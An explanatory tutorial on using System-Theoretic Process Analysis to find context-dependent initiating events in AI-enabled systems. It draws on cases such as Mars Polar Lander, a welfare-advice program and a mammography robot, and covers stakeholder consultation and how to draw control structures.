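# Using STPA to find context-dependent initiating events in AI-enabled systems

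## How STPA explains accidents, and what an initiating event is

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised it. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* lists cars, aircraft, medical devices, chemical plants and nuclear power among its uses. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) is the working reference for both.

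### Two explanations of an accident

The older explanation treats an accident as a chain of failures. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at a certain operating pressure the tank bursts and throws fragments at people and equipment. Under this explanation, the remedies are to keep the moisture out, use stronger metal, or put a barrier around the tank. If each link in the chain fails at random and at a measurable rate, an analyst can also combine the probabilities to estimate how often the whole chain will occur.

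This works as long as the parts behave the same way together as they do alone and each event affects only the next one in line. Leveson and Thomas accept that both assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of earlier decades. Their objection concerns software and people, whose errors do not occur at random as failures from worn bearings do. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, adds that a chain runs in only one direction, so it cannot represent feedback, and that it includes events but not the reasons for them. For example, it can show that a pilot pulled a lever, but not what the pilot thought was happening at the time.

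STAMP attributes a loss to inadequate control, meaning that something or someone was responsible for keeping the system within limits, and the system left those limits anyway. Engineers write the limits down as safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Control is defined broadly enough to include a relief valve that controls pressure as well as the maintenance procedures, regulators and courts that influence how a plant behaves. Broken parts are one of several ways in which control becomes inadequate, so STAMP still covers the chain of failures as a special case.

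The two explanations can lead to different repairs. Leveson and Thomas report a case from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots had no sign that they had braked enough and kept pushing. The better repair was therefore in the software, but someone thinking in terms of parts would have fitted stronger pedals or blamed the pilots.

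This explanation depends on a distinction between reliability and safety that people new to the field often miss. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of losses, and it is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. A car that will not start in its own driveway is unreliable but harms nobody. A system can also be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. Leveson describes a Navy test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead, as planned, and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in front of the dummy, so the software launched a live missile instead. Every component met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the launch.

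### The control loop, and a lander that cut its engines

STAMP describes control as a loop. A *controller* (a person, an organisation or a program) acts on a *controlled process* through *control actions*. *Feedback* from the process updates the controller's *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. In people, this is a mental model. A *control algorithm*, or in people a way of deciding, selects the next action based on this model. Even a sound algorithm can therefore select a disastrous action if the process model is wrong.

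Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999, is the standard example. To land, it had to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and finally its descent engines. The flight software was the controller of those engines and had to shut them down as soon as the legs touched the ground, because engines that kept firing could damage the craft. Sensors on the legs supplied the feedback. For this purpose, the process model had one entry, landed or not landed, and the algorithm had one rule, which was to shut down the engines if the craft had landed.

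The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the sensors, which sent a brief signal, also within their design. The software engineers had the program start reading the sensors early to spread the load on the processor, so it registered a touchdown in mid-air. It shut the engines down at 40 metres. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, gives the impact speed as 22 metres per second, about 50 miles an hour.

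Thomas points out that nobody caught this because the flaw lay in the combination of parts. The hardware engineers would have seen sensors working to specification, the software engineers a program working as designed, and the operators a sequence that matched the plan. Thomas also borrows four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process and a model of it. The lander's software had a sound goal and full power over the engines, but it lacked feedback that could distinguish a landing from an unfolding leg, which made its model wrong.

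The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so the early shutdown is an inference. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) covers a long list of possible failures, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* shows that the review board also found loss of control and unexpectedly hard surface conditions plausible. Later tests made the early shutdown the most probable cause. Leveson and Thomas write that the software requirements left out the false signals, while Dr. Dobb's reports a requirement to ignore them that never described what they were. If the second account is right, one could argue that the software did fail. STAMP's explanation depends little on which account is right, because in both, engineers knew about the signals but the programmers did not get that knowledge in a form they could use.

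Once we know what happened, we can also describe the lander's accident as a chain of events: the legs unfold, the sensors shake, the program registers a touchdown, and the engines stop. The two approaches differ in what they lead an analyst to look for beforehand. An analyst listing the ways each part can break has no reason to write down "the legs unfold normally". If the analyst instead asks when an engine shutdown would be dangerous, they quickly arrive at "while still in the air", and then have to ask what could make the software register a landing there.

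### The four steps and their vocabulary

STPA turns that second line of questioning into a procedure:

1. The analysts agree with stakeholders on the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, a model of all the controllers, what each one controls and what feedback it receives.
3. They take every control action in turn and ask in which contexts it would lead to a hazard if the controller withheld it, gave it, mistimed it, or stopped it too soon or too late.
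4. They work out loss scenarios that explain how each of these unsafe actions could come about, and how a safe action could fail to take effect.

The terms in these steps have fixed meanings, and the lander supplies an instance of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable | Destruction of the spacecraft and the end of its mission |
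| Hazard | A system state that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, leads to a loss | The spacecraft descends too fast to survive contact with the ground |
| Context | The conditions of system, people and surroundings that make a control action safe or unsafe | The spacecraft is still in the air |
| Unsafe control action (UCA) | A control action that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard | The software commands engine shutdown while the spacecraft is still in the air |
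| Loss scenario | An account of why a UCA occurs, or why a safe control action does not take proper effect | The unfolding legs shake the sensors, the program is already reading them, and it registers a touchdown |

Whether a control action such as engine shutdown is safe depends on its context. Shutting down the engine in the air destroys the spacecraft, but the mission depends on shutdown once the spacecraft is on the ground, so withholding it then would also be a UCA. An STPA entry that names an action without a context is therefore incomplete.

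### What an initiating event is

None of the four steps produces a list of initiating events. The term comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a reactor might suffer core damage or release radioactive material. A 2013 glossary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains it with the example of a parachutist. The jump is the initiating event. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it doesn't, the reserve may still open, and the jumper dies only if both fail. The initiating event starts the sequence and creates the need for a response, and whether an accident follows depends on whether the responses work. An initiating event can occur without anything breaking, as it does here when the jumper jumps on purpose.

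The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives the current definition. An initiating event is a disturbance to an operating plant that challenges its control and safety systems and could lead to an undesirable end state if those systems fail. It changes the plant's condition in a way that requires a response. People, equipment inside the plant and forces outside it can all cause initiating events.

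PRA separates the initiating event from whatever lies behind it. In the 2022 American standard for nuclear risk assessment, which GlobalSpec excerpts, a plant struck by a hurricane may shut down automatically, its operators may shut it down by hand, or it may simply carry on running. The first two cases are initiating events and the third is not, although the storm is the same. The arithmetic is a product:

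frequency of the initiating event = frequency of the hurricane × probability that a hurricane disturbs the plant

If a site has a hurricane once in ten years and one hurricane in four forces a shutdown, the initiating event has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 a year, or once in forty years. The standard calls the storm a "hazard event", which can confuse people who move between the two methods. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that a hazard in PRA is usually a concrete threat such as a fire, a flood or a tornado. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system itself, late in the sequence of events leading to an accident.

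An analyst who needs initiating events therefore has to identify them from the loss scenarios, which takes judgement because a scenario mixes standing conditions with occurrences. In the lander, the decision to read the sensors early was a standing condition, a *causal factor* that had been in the code since long before the descent. The unfolding of the legs was the occurrence that started the accident sequence, so it is the natural candidate for the initiating event.

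Not every occurrence in an accident scenario is an initiating event. Koivisto applied STPA to a backup system that keeps water over the spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. In one scenario, an operator connects the pump to an empty tank, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or the operator misunderstood the situation. The operator uses the backup only after the main cooling has stopped working, so in a PRA the loss of main cooling would be the initiating event and the wrong connection would be a failed response to it. Koivisto found STPA promising as a source of scenarios but concluded that getting its results into a risk model needs more research. The NRC's appendix on the search for initiating events lists fifteen techniques. STPA is not one of them, but applicants may use other approaches if they justify them.

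### Events that are harmless somewhere else

An initiating event is context-dependent if the same occurrence does no harm under other conditions. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington state, where car ferries link islands to the mainland. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Such movement is a reasonable sign of theft in a car park, but on a ferry every parked car moves with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, so nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived.

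No device malfunctioned, and no list of faulty parts would have included "the ship leaves the dock". The ship's departure and the device's reaction to it were both routine. They caused a loss, in this case of transport, only in combination and on a deck full of cars that had to drive off.

Events like this become harder to see when several controllers are involved. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. To prevent pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in flight, its software blocked them until switches in the landing gear registered the aircraft's weight. The touchdown was unusually soft, which is normally a sign of good flying, but there was also a crosswind, and the switches did not trip. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still in the air. The pilots expected the reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, to deploy as usual,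 so they called for high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers were still stowed, the engines drove the aircraft forwards, and it ended up against a highway embankment.

Road-vehicle safety engineers use a related term, *triggering condition*, for a condition of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour by exposing a weakness in the system. In PRA terms, context corresponds to the second factor in the hurricane example. How often an event starts an accident depends on how often it happens and how often the conditions are wrong when it does. An analyst who leaves out the conditions will either dismiss the event as harmless or count every instance of it as dangerous.

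### Why AI components make such events common

The lander and the ferry involved ordinary programs, whose rules somebody had written and could look up afterwards. A component built by machine learning differs in ways that make context-dependent events more frequent and harder to foresee. This claim is based on how such components work, not on accident statistics.

A trained model's behaviour comes from data. Developers collect examples, choose a measure of success and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up applying. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector learned from footage in which nearly all pedestrians walked upright on dry streets. It may have come to depend on the outline of the legs, or on the contrast between coat and asphalt. The first heavy snowfall could then be an initiating event,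 but an engineer could not tell this from the code, because the code does not show which features the detector depends on.

Learned components also lack a full specification. Developers can require a detector to find pedestrians, but they use machine learning because they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A failure is a departure from a specification, so when the specification doesn't cover a case, there may be no definite answer to whether the component failed. A missed pedestrian in the snow might be a fault in the model, a gap in the data or a use for which nobody intended the car. An analyst who explains accidents as chains of failures must settle that question before identifying the first failure. With STPA, the analyst can start from the context in which failing to brake would be dangerous, and leave open what was to blame.

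The third difference is that a model can do what its developers trained it to do and still be unsafe in a new setting. A test score is an average over the tested conditions, and it holds for other conditions only to the extent that they are similar. Conditions change after a system goes into service. The operator may expand to another city, a supplier may replace a camera, or the people who work with the system may change their habits. None of these changes is a malfunction, and most will do no harm, but any of them can put the model in a context where a previously safe output is unsafe.

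Redundancy, the usual defence against random failure, gives little protection here because two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake on the same input, much as the rental cars on the ferry all disabled themselves on the same crossing. Protection has to come from elsewhere in the control structure. Thomas sketches a control structure for a test vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software, with a separate monitor, an emergency stop and two safety drivers. Each of these is a controller or a means of control, and each depends on feedback that could mislead it. A safety driver who has watched the car brake correctly for weeks also has a process model, and the first snowfall may make it wrong at the same time as the detector's.

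## Agreeing with stakeholders on losses, hazards and the system boundary

The first step of STPA establishes which outcomes would be unacceptable and who has the means to prevent them. Analysts need to know both before they can ask whether an event such as a first snowfall matters. This step takes little knowledge of how the software works and consists mostly of asking people what they stand to lose, then writing the answers in a fixed form. The later steps search for ways to reach the hazards identified here, so a loss that nobody mentions at the start may never enter the analysis.

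### From what people value to what the system must do

Welfare caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola, which advises them on whether an applicant is eligible for benefits. As de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues explain in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), Avola applies rules that people wrote from the legislation and does not learn from data. Step 1 would be much the same for a trained model, because it concerns what the city does to applicants, not how the program arrives at its advice. The entries that follow illustrate the form and do not come from the study.

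Leveson and Thomas start with the stakeholders, such as users, operators, producers and customers. Each says what they value or want to achieve, and the analyst turns each value into a loss. Applicants value an income they are entitled to, so one loss is that an eligible person goes without benefits (L-1). The city also wants to avoid paying public money to people who are not entitled to it (L-2), and applicants want to be able to contest a wrong decision (L-3). Any stakeholder may name a loss, but the wording should not mention a component or a cause, because "loss through software error" would exclude the same harm when a caseworker causes it. The team also records any loss it decides to leave out.

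The next step is to draw the system boundary around the things that the people responsible for the system can at least partly control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, where a radioactive release, a nearby town and the direction of the wind might together kill people. Engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the town is. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment. Similarly, the city controls Avola's rules, its caseworkers' instructions and its complaints procedure, but not whether an applicant has savings to live on.

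A hazard has to pass three tests:

- It is a state of the whole system, so neither a broken part nor the weather qualifies.
- It leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, though it need not do so every time.
- It is a state that nobody ever wants the system to be in. "Aircraft in flight" fails here, since flying is what aircraft are for.

The analyst writes each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a reference to the losses it can lead to. Inverting the condition gives the safety constraint.

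| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The city decides a claim on facts that do not match the applicant's circumstances [L-1, L-2] | SC-1: The city must decide claims on facts that match the applicant's circumstances [H-1] |
| H-2: The city leaves a claim undecided after the applicant's income has run out [L-1] | SC-2: The city must decide a claim before the applicant's income runs out [H-2] |
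| H-3: The city refuses a claim without reasons that the applicant can check [L-3] | SC-3: The city must give reasons that the applicant can check with every refusal [H-3] |

The references in brackets let a team rank its losses once and apply that ranking to everything it finds later. They also show gaps, because if no hazard is linked to a loss, the analysis will not help prevent it.

A constraint can also specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For H-1, the city must discover that it used wrong facts and correct the decision before the applicant loses income. Neither kind of constraint should prescribe a solution. "A second caseworker must check every refusal" may turn out to be a good idea, but requiring it at this stage would rule out better ones.

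Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, because people cannot easily see what is missing from a long list. If a large project needs more detail, the team can ask what somebody would have to control to prevent a given hazard. For example, keeping an aircraft from coming too close to objects on the ground requires control of its deceleration, acceleration and steering. Each of these produces sub-hazards, such as too little deceleration after landing, and these lead to numerical constraints, such as a minimum braking rate. The list stays open because later steps may uncover new hazards.

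### Three common errors, with corrections

The most common error is to list a cause as a hazard. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI under the name PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its guideline works through the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The first hazard it lists for the use of COMPAS in court is that the judge does not understand the prediction or misunderstands it. By Leveson and Thomas's tests this is a cause, because it names one component, the judge, and one way it can go wrong. An analyst who starts there will look for reasons why judges misunderstand predictions, and may never consider a case where the judge understands the prediction but the program has based it on somebody else's criminal record. A corrected entry that covers both cases would be "The court sentences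 a defendant on a wrong estimate of their risk of reoffending", with references to the loss of justice and the judge's loss of credibility.

Whether an entry is a hazard or a cause can depend on the system boundary. The same guideline lists "the curated data is not anonymized" as a hazard. This is reasonable if the system under analysis is the process that produces the dataset, because the entry describes a state of that system's product. If the system is instead the court that uses the finished program, the same entry is a cause. Teams that disagree about whether something is a hazard may therefore have different boundaries in mind, so it helps to agree on the boundary first.

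The second error is a hazard that nobody in the system can control. Suppose the welfare team writes "The applicant has not reported a change in their household". The city can't make people report changes, so inverting this sentence produces a constraint that nobody in the system can enforce. The team can replace it with H-1, which concerns what the city does with the facts it has. The unreported change then becomes a condition of the environment, which the analyst will need later as a context. The opposite error is to place something outside the boundary when somebody in the system controls it. If the city chooses which databases to consult and how old a record may be, stale records are partly within its control.

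With general-purpose AI, a vague system boundary can hide whether anybody could control a given hazard. For this reason, Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too loose a boundary for a text-to-image program. They narrowed it to generating and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. That boundary includes the people who write the prompt, set the safety filters and decide to publish.

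The third error is to leave out a loss because nobody asked the people who would suffer it. Rismani and colleagues also analysed a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. They list ten kinds of stakeholder in their notes and record that carers, who often worry about the patient, want to protect their own mental health. The final list has four losses: the patient's life or health, quality of life, efficiency and money. The carer's health is not listed separately, and the two hazards for the device in operation are a dose that is too large and one that is too small. A device that always gave the right dose but frightened the carer with alarms every night would therefore count as free of hazards. The information for this analysis came from two researchers in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning based on trial and reward. A conversation with carers might have led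 to the loss "A carer's health suffers from constant vigilance" and the hazard "The insulin system gives the carer no reliable way to tell whether the patient is safe".

### Whom to ask

Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. That covers the people who pay for a system and those who license it, but AI systems often harm others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Members of the public suffered harm in 39% of these incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some overlap between the groups. "The public" here means people doing ordinary things they could not avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that harms to autonomy, the most common kind in its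 data, fell on somebody other than the end user in all but one case. These figures are only a rough guide because they depend on which incidents people report, but they are a good reason to consider losses to people other than users.

The word "user" can be misleading. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses STPA to build a documented argument that an AI system is ethical. It bases the argument on users' requirements and gives loss of fairness as an example of a loss. Its case study is a program that shortlists job applicants. Recruiters operate such a program, but the applicants are the ones who miss out on a job if it is unfair, so an analyst would have to count them as users or consult them separately.

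Each group knows things that the documents usually leave out:

- **Operators** know the order in which work actually happens, which checks people skip when they are busy and what they do when they distrust the machine.
- **People affected** know what a mistake costs them and which instructions they can't follow.
- **Developers** know what the software takes for granted. With a trained model, they also know which choices were theirs, such as the data and the alarm thresholds, and which behaviour they merely observed.
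- **Managers** know who can delay a launch, what targets the staff are under and which supplier has to agree to a change.
- **Regulators and ombudsmen** see complaints from many separate cases. They can also say what evidence they would need before they could step in.

Affected people may be hard to reach or have good reasons not to talk to the organisation that makes decisions about them. De Troya and colleagues suggest involving ombudsmen and civil society organisations, who already act on citizens' behalf and have some of the technical and legal knowledge that citizens often need to make their case. This is a sensible partial substitute, but advocates mostly hear from people who sought help, and those who gave up without complaining may have had different problems.

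### How to ask

Interviews suit knowledge that people would rather not share in front of colleagues, such as which rules everybody ignores. Workshops are better at revealing that two departments each believe the other is doing a check. For the sequence of work, it helps to draw the process and let people correct the drawing, because many people who can't say what the hazards are can immediately see that a box is in the wrong place. At each step, the analyst asks who acts, what that person needs to know, how they find it out, and what happens if the step comes too early or the patient or customer can't do their part.

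De Troya and colleagues gave their participants a worksheet with eleven questions. Several would work for almost any system: where participants would place themselves on the map, what was missing from it, what assumptions they had needed to make, and which past experiences they had drawn on. The question about past experiences is especially useful to an STPA analyst because a real case includes the context in which it happened.

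The way an analyst asks about harms also influences which ones people think of. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows developers possible harms while they are building an AI application. Before using it, most participants anticipated harms by imagining how the system could fail. Afterwards, they thought more about people indirectly affected and about harms that lead to further harms. An analyst who opens a workshop with "What could go wrong with the model?" therefore risks getting a list of malfunctions, when STPA is meant to find more than those.

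Stories seem to help as well. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares people who read and discussed stories about an AI system with people who only read them and with a control group. The analysis sorted their answers into 17 types of harm and measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i. H would be 0 if all the answers were of one type, and log₂ 17, or about 4.09, if they were spread evenly over all 17 types. The control group scored 2.329, the readers 2.927 and the group that also discussed the stories 3.701. Raising 2 to the power of H shows that the answers were as varied as an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types respectively. Three types (damage to health, loss of a service and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the control group's answers. Only the discussion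 group mentioned cultural harms and violence aided by technology.

Entropy measures variety, so far-fetched harms would raise it as much as serious ones. An analyst could still use the technique by asking a group to follow a specific person through a specific day with the system, then sifting the results.

### Turning a remark into an entry

Stakeholders do not use STPA's terms and do not need to learn them. The analyst can sort each remark by which part of the analysis it affects. If a stakeholder names something a person would not accept losing, the analyst records a loss. If they describe circumstances in which a normally harmless action would do damage, the analyst records a context. If their remark shows that somebody makes decisions without learning what happened last time, it points to a missing feedback path.

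The examples in this table come from de Troya and colleagues' workshops and from *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The right-hand column shows how an analyst might write them up.

| What people pointed out | What it becomes | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| A freedom-of-information request is too high a barrier for most citizens | Loss | A person cannot contest a wrong decision |
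| A database check may fail because the applicant's data is out of date | Context | The caseworker approves a refusal *while the applicant's record is out of date* |
| Nobody outside can tell what the incident reports to Avola's developer contain | Possible missing feedback path | The developer does not learn that many complaints concern the same rule |
| Getting into position for a mammogram can be physically and psychologically hard after a spinal injury | Context and feedback path | The radiographer starts the robot *while the patient is in pain*; the patient needs an easy way to signal this |

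The remark about incident reports was a question, so it did not establish that there was a problem with them. An analyst has to check such a point before recording it as a fact. The researchers obtained the city's internal assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, which showed that the city did not track error metrics. They concluded that staff might be handling complaints one at a time without anybody noticing a pattern, in which case nobody would ask the developer for a correction.

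When asked about losses and hazards, stakeholders sometimes offer causes or solutions instead. "We never have enough time" is a reason why an action goes wrong, so the analyst saves it for the loss scenarios in step 4. "The threshold should be higher" is a solution, so the analyst can ask what the speaker hopes to prevent.

### Three analyses and the people behind them

Rismani and colleagues chose three AI systems that differed in technology and use: a linear model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, the insulin program, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author did the STPA for each and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the work.

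Access to stakeholders varied a great deal. For the sepsis system, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin program, there were monthly meetings with the two researchers over eight months (the study's supplement says every two weeks). For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on both artists and people involved in developing the models.

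In their analyses, the researchers identified 14 losses and divided them into three kinds. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones, such as death or injury. *Performance-related* losses include lost time, money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are harms to people or groups that fit neither category, such as loss of privacy, autonomy or creative freedom. Only two of the 14 were safety-critical, while seven were performance-related and five were sociotechnical. An analyst who asked only about death, injury and damage would have found no losses for the image generators.

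The division is a useful checklist, but a single label can cover different losses. For the image generators, "loss of reputation" covers both artists' concern for their own reputation and identity and developers' concern for the reputation of their team and company. A strict filter might protect the company while making an artist's work impossible, and an analysis with a single entry for both would not show the conflict. It would be safer to name who suffers each loss.

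The researchers also drew three boundaries for each system, around processes such as preparing data, developing the model and using it, and made a control diagram for each boundary, nine in all. They did not draw a boundary around the model itself because developers choose its data and design but have limited control over what it learns. With separate boundaries, a team can become absorbed in one process and forget the others. Rismani and colleagues reply that control actions and feedback connect the diagrams, so a team can still trace a hazard in the data to a loss in use; this works only if someone follows the connections.

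In the mammography study, the people consulted had more influence on the design. Stefanakos and colleagues are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions that breast screening requires. Staff cannot hold the patient during the X-ray because of the radiation. A radiographer on the team helped map the existing procedure, roboticists said which tasks the robot could safely take over, and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, described what makes positioning difficult. Their advice led the team to add comfort checks and points where a patient can communicate discomfort. The resulting diagram has eight main stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient.

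The researchers then examined this diagram with two methods. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) applies guide words such as "omission", "early" and "late" to each step, and the team used it for technical and procedural faults. They used STPA only for actions by radiographers and patients, such as triggering the X-ray before the patient is stable or moving before the robot has let go. They also listed seven user errors that could recur at any stage:

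1. missing a step
2. receiving unclear feedback
3. misreading a status indicator
4. acting too early or too late
5. trusting the automation too much
6. being physically or mentally limited in interacting with the robot
7. misinterpreting an instruction

Unclear feedback and physical limits are reasons for unsafe actions, not actions themselves, so a stricter analysis would have listed them as causal factors. A more serious limitation is that the STPA did not cover the robot's own commands. The robot's software is also a controller, and it could issue a command that is unsafe in context even if no person makes an error.

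All 19 original requirements became stricter, nine of them at least partly because of STPA. The team also added eight requirements: three from STPA alone, three from SHARD alone and two from both. One of the STPA requirements is that the robot must show when an automated decision, such as its reading of the patient's posture, is provisional. The analysis changed the specification, but the results come from a modelled procedure and a research prototype and do not yet show that patients are safer.

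Even here, the severity scale did not fully reflect what stakeholders might lose. Its only level for non-physical harm is "annoyance", although the researchers point out that such harm can extend to deep distress and loss of dignity. The scale would give a humiliating screening session the same rating as a short delay, even though the humiliation might keep a patient away from later screenings.

De Troya and colleagues studied what people can learn about Avola from a public register of algorithms, and whether outsiders could help map what the register omits. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two members of an ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended three-hour mapping workshops, held separately for municipal staff and outsiders. After a short introduction to STPA, each participant spent 40 minutes annotating a large printed map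 that the researchers had drafted, then another 40 minutes comparing notes with others.

Participants' additions depended on their position. Municipal staff added the political side, such as the aldermen who commission the system and approve it before use. The civil society participants added routes for complaints and asked who had done the risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version. The ombudsman staff added least. One of them called the approach "a completely different way of thinking" from their work, which begins with what happened to a person.

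The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves, so the participants influenced the control structure far more directly than the list of losses. The researchers described four loss scenarios: a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation, the complaints procedure fails to reveal the pattern, the ombudsman cannot get the details needed to help, and outside groups lack the evidence to go to court. No citizens, caseworkers or developers took part, so the study left out both the people who would suffer the first loss and those whose action would cause it.

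### Whether stakeholder input makes a measurable difference

None of the three studies measured this. De Troya and colleagues write that their scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone, which is believable because the register contains very little detail. But the researchers also had interviews, the internal assessment and a large literature on people who trust automation too much. An analyst with those materials and no workshop might have found some of the same scenarios. The MammoBot study's tables trace each requirement to SHARD or STPA, not to the person whose knowledge prompted it. Rismani and colleagues' three cases had different amounts of stakeholder contact, but they were also completely different systems, so their lists of losses cannot show what the contact contributed.

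The nearest evidence comes from outside STPA. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked nearly 300 people of varied backgrounds about possible uses of AI, the harms and benefits of each use, and the harms of not developing it. Their answers complement experts' lists and include impeded personal growth, hindered creative work and a lost opportunity to address loneliness. Experts discussed environmental harm and the working conditions of people who label data, which the participants seldom raised. Each group noticed things that the other tended to miss, which is an argument for asking both. The study doesn't show how many extra hazards a team would find in a particular system by talking to stakeholders. Measuring that would require giving two teams the same documents, letting only one of them talk to stakeholders, and comparing both sets of results with what later went wrong.

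### Where consultation goes wrong

Everybody in aviation agrees that a crash is a loss, but stakeholders in an AI-enabled system may not agree on what counts as one. For example, stricter eligibility checks save public money but also lead to more wrongful refusals, and two people can look at the same figures and disagree about which matters more. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule that any stakeholder may name a loss, the team can list both wasted public money and wrongful refusals, then argue about how to rank them. Somebody with the authority to decide must then do so, and the record should show who decided and why. STPA cannot make that decision, but as Rismani and colleagues argue, it can make an omission visible enough for others to challenge.

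That only helps people who are in a position to challenge it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 practitioners and ten interviews, and found that commercial priorities are the main reason companies involve stakeholders in practice. A company that already interviews customers may believe it has done this part of STPA, although those interviews were meant to find out what would sell.

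Even when analysts invite other people to contribute, the analysts still decide what to keep. It helps to record who raised each loss and to give that person a reason if the team drops it. Separate sessions, like those in the Avola study, may also let people speak more freely than they would in front of an organisation they depend on. Some people will contribute little to a diagram because diagrams don't suit what they know. The ombudsman staff noticed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. An analyst could ask people like them to tell the story of a case, then translate it into losses and contexts.

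Staff also tend to describe the procedure they are supposed to follow. According to the register, Avola only supports caseworkers, who make the final decision. A civil society participant pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's advice, which would make agreeing much easier than disagreeing. The study included no caseworkers, so this remained a guess. Staff can answer "How do you check the recommendation?" by reciting the manual. That is harder to do with "Tell me about the last time you overruled it", and difficulty answering would also be informative. Where possible, the analyst should watch the work as well.

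Finally, the consultation may come too late. The charity's representatives spoke to the MammoBot team while the procedure was still a drawing, so the team could add a comfort check by changing the drawing. Avola, which an outside contractor had built, was already in use when de Troya and colleagues held their workshops. At that stage, a newly discovered loss can still lead to a better complaints procedure or a clearer letter to applicants, but changing the program means reopening a contract and testing the rules again. A team that wants stakeholders to influence the system's design has to consult them before it settles the requirements.

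## Drawing the control structure around an AI component

A safety constraint has no effect until someone or something is responsible for meeting it. In step 2 of STPA, analysts draw the control structure to show who or what shares that responsibility. By convention, authority runs from top to bottom, so downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. Sideways arrows show other information, such as messages between colleagues of equal rank.

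An arrow means that a channel for a command or report exists, or will exist once the system is built. It doesn't mean that anyone sends the command or report in time or that the receiver complies. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic controllers, who have authority over pilots even though pilots may disobey them to keep the flight safe. If analysts left out every instruction that people sometimes ignore, they would lose many of the arrows they most need to examine.

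### From responsibilities to arrows

Suppose a company is testing a self-driving car with a safety driver on board, and the car's software includes a pedestrian detector that learned from footage. One constraint from step 1 is that the car must keep a safe distance from people on foot. The analysts then work in this order:

1. They name the controllers and what each one controls.
2. They divide the constraint into responsibilities and give each to a controller.
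3. For each responsibility, they list the control actions that the controller needs.
4. They write down what the controller has to know in order to choose well, which belongs in its process model, and then the feedback that could supply this knowledge.

| Controller and responsibility | Control action | What it has to know | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software: brake for people in the car's path | Brake | Whether somebody is in the path | Output of the pedestrian detector |
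| Safety driver: take over when the software misjudges the road | Brake, steer, switch off the software | What the software has missed | View of the road, display of detected objects |
| Operations manager: send cars out only in conditions the software can handle | Release or recall a car | The weather, and how well the detector works in it | Forecast, test results for each kind of weather |
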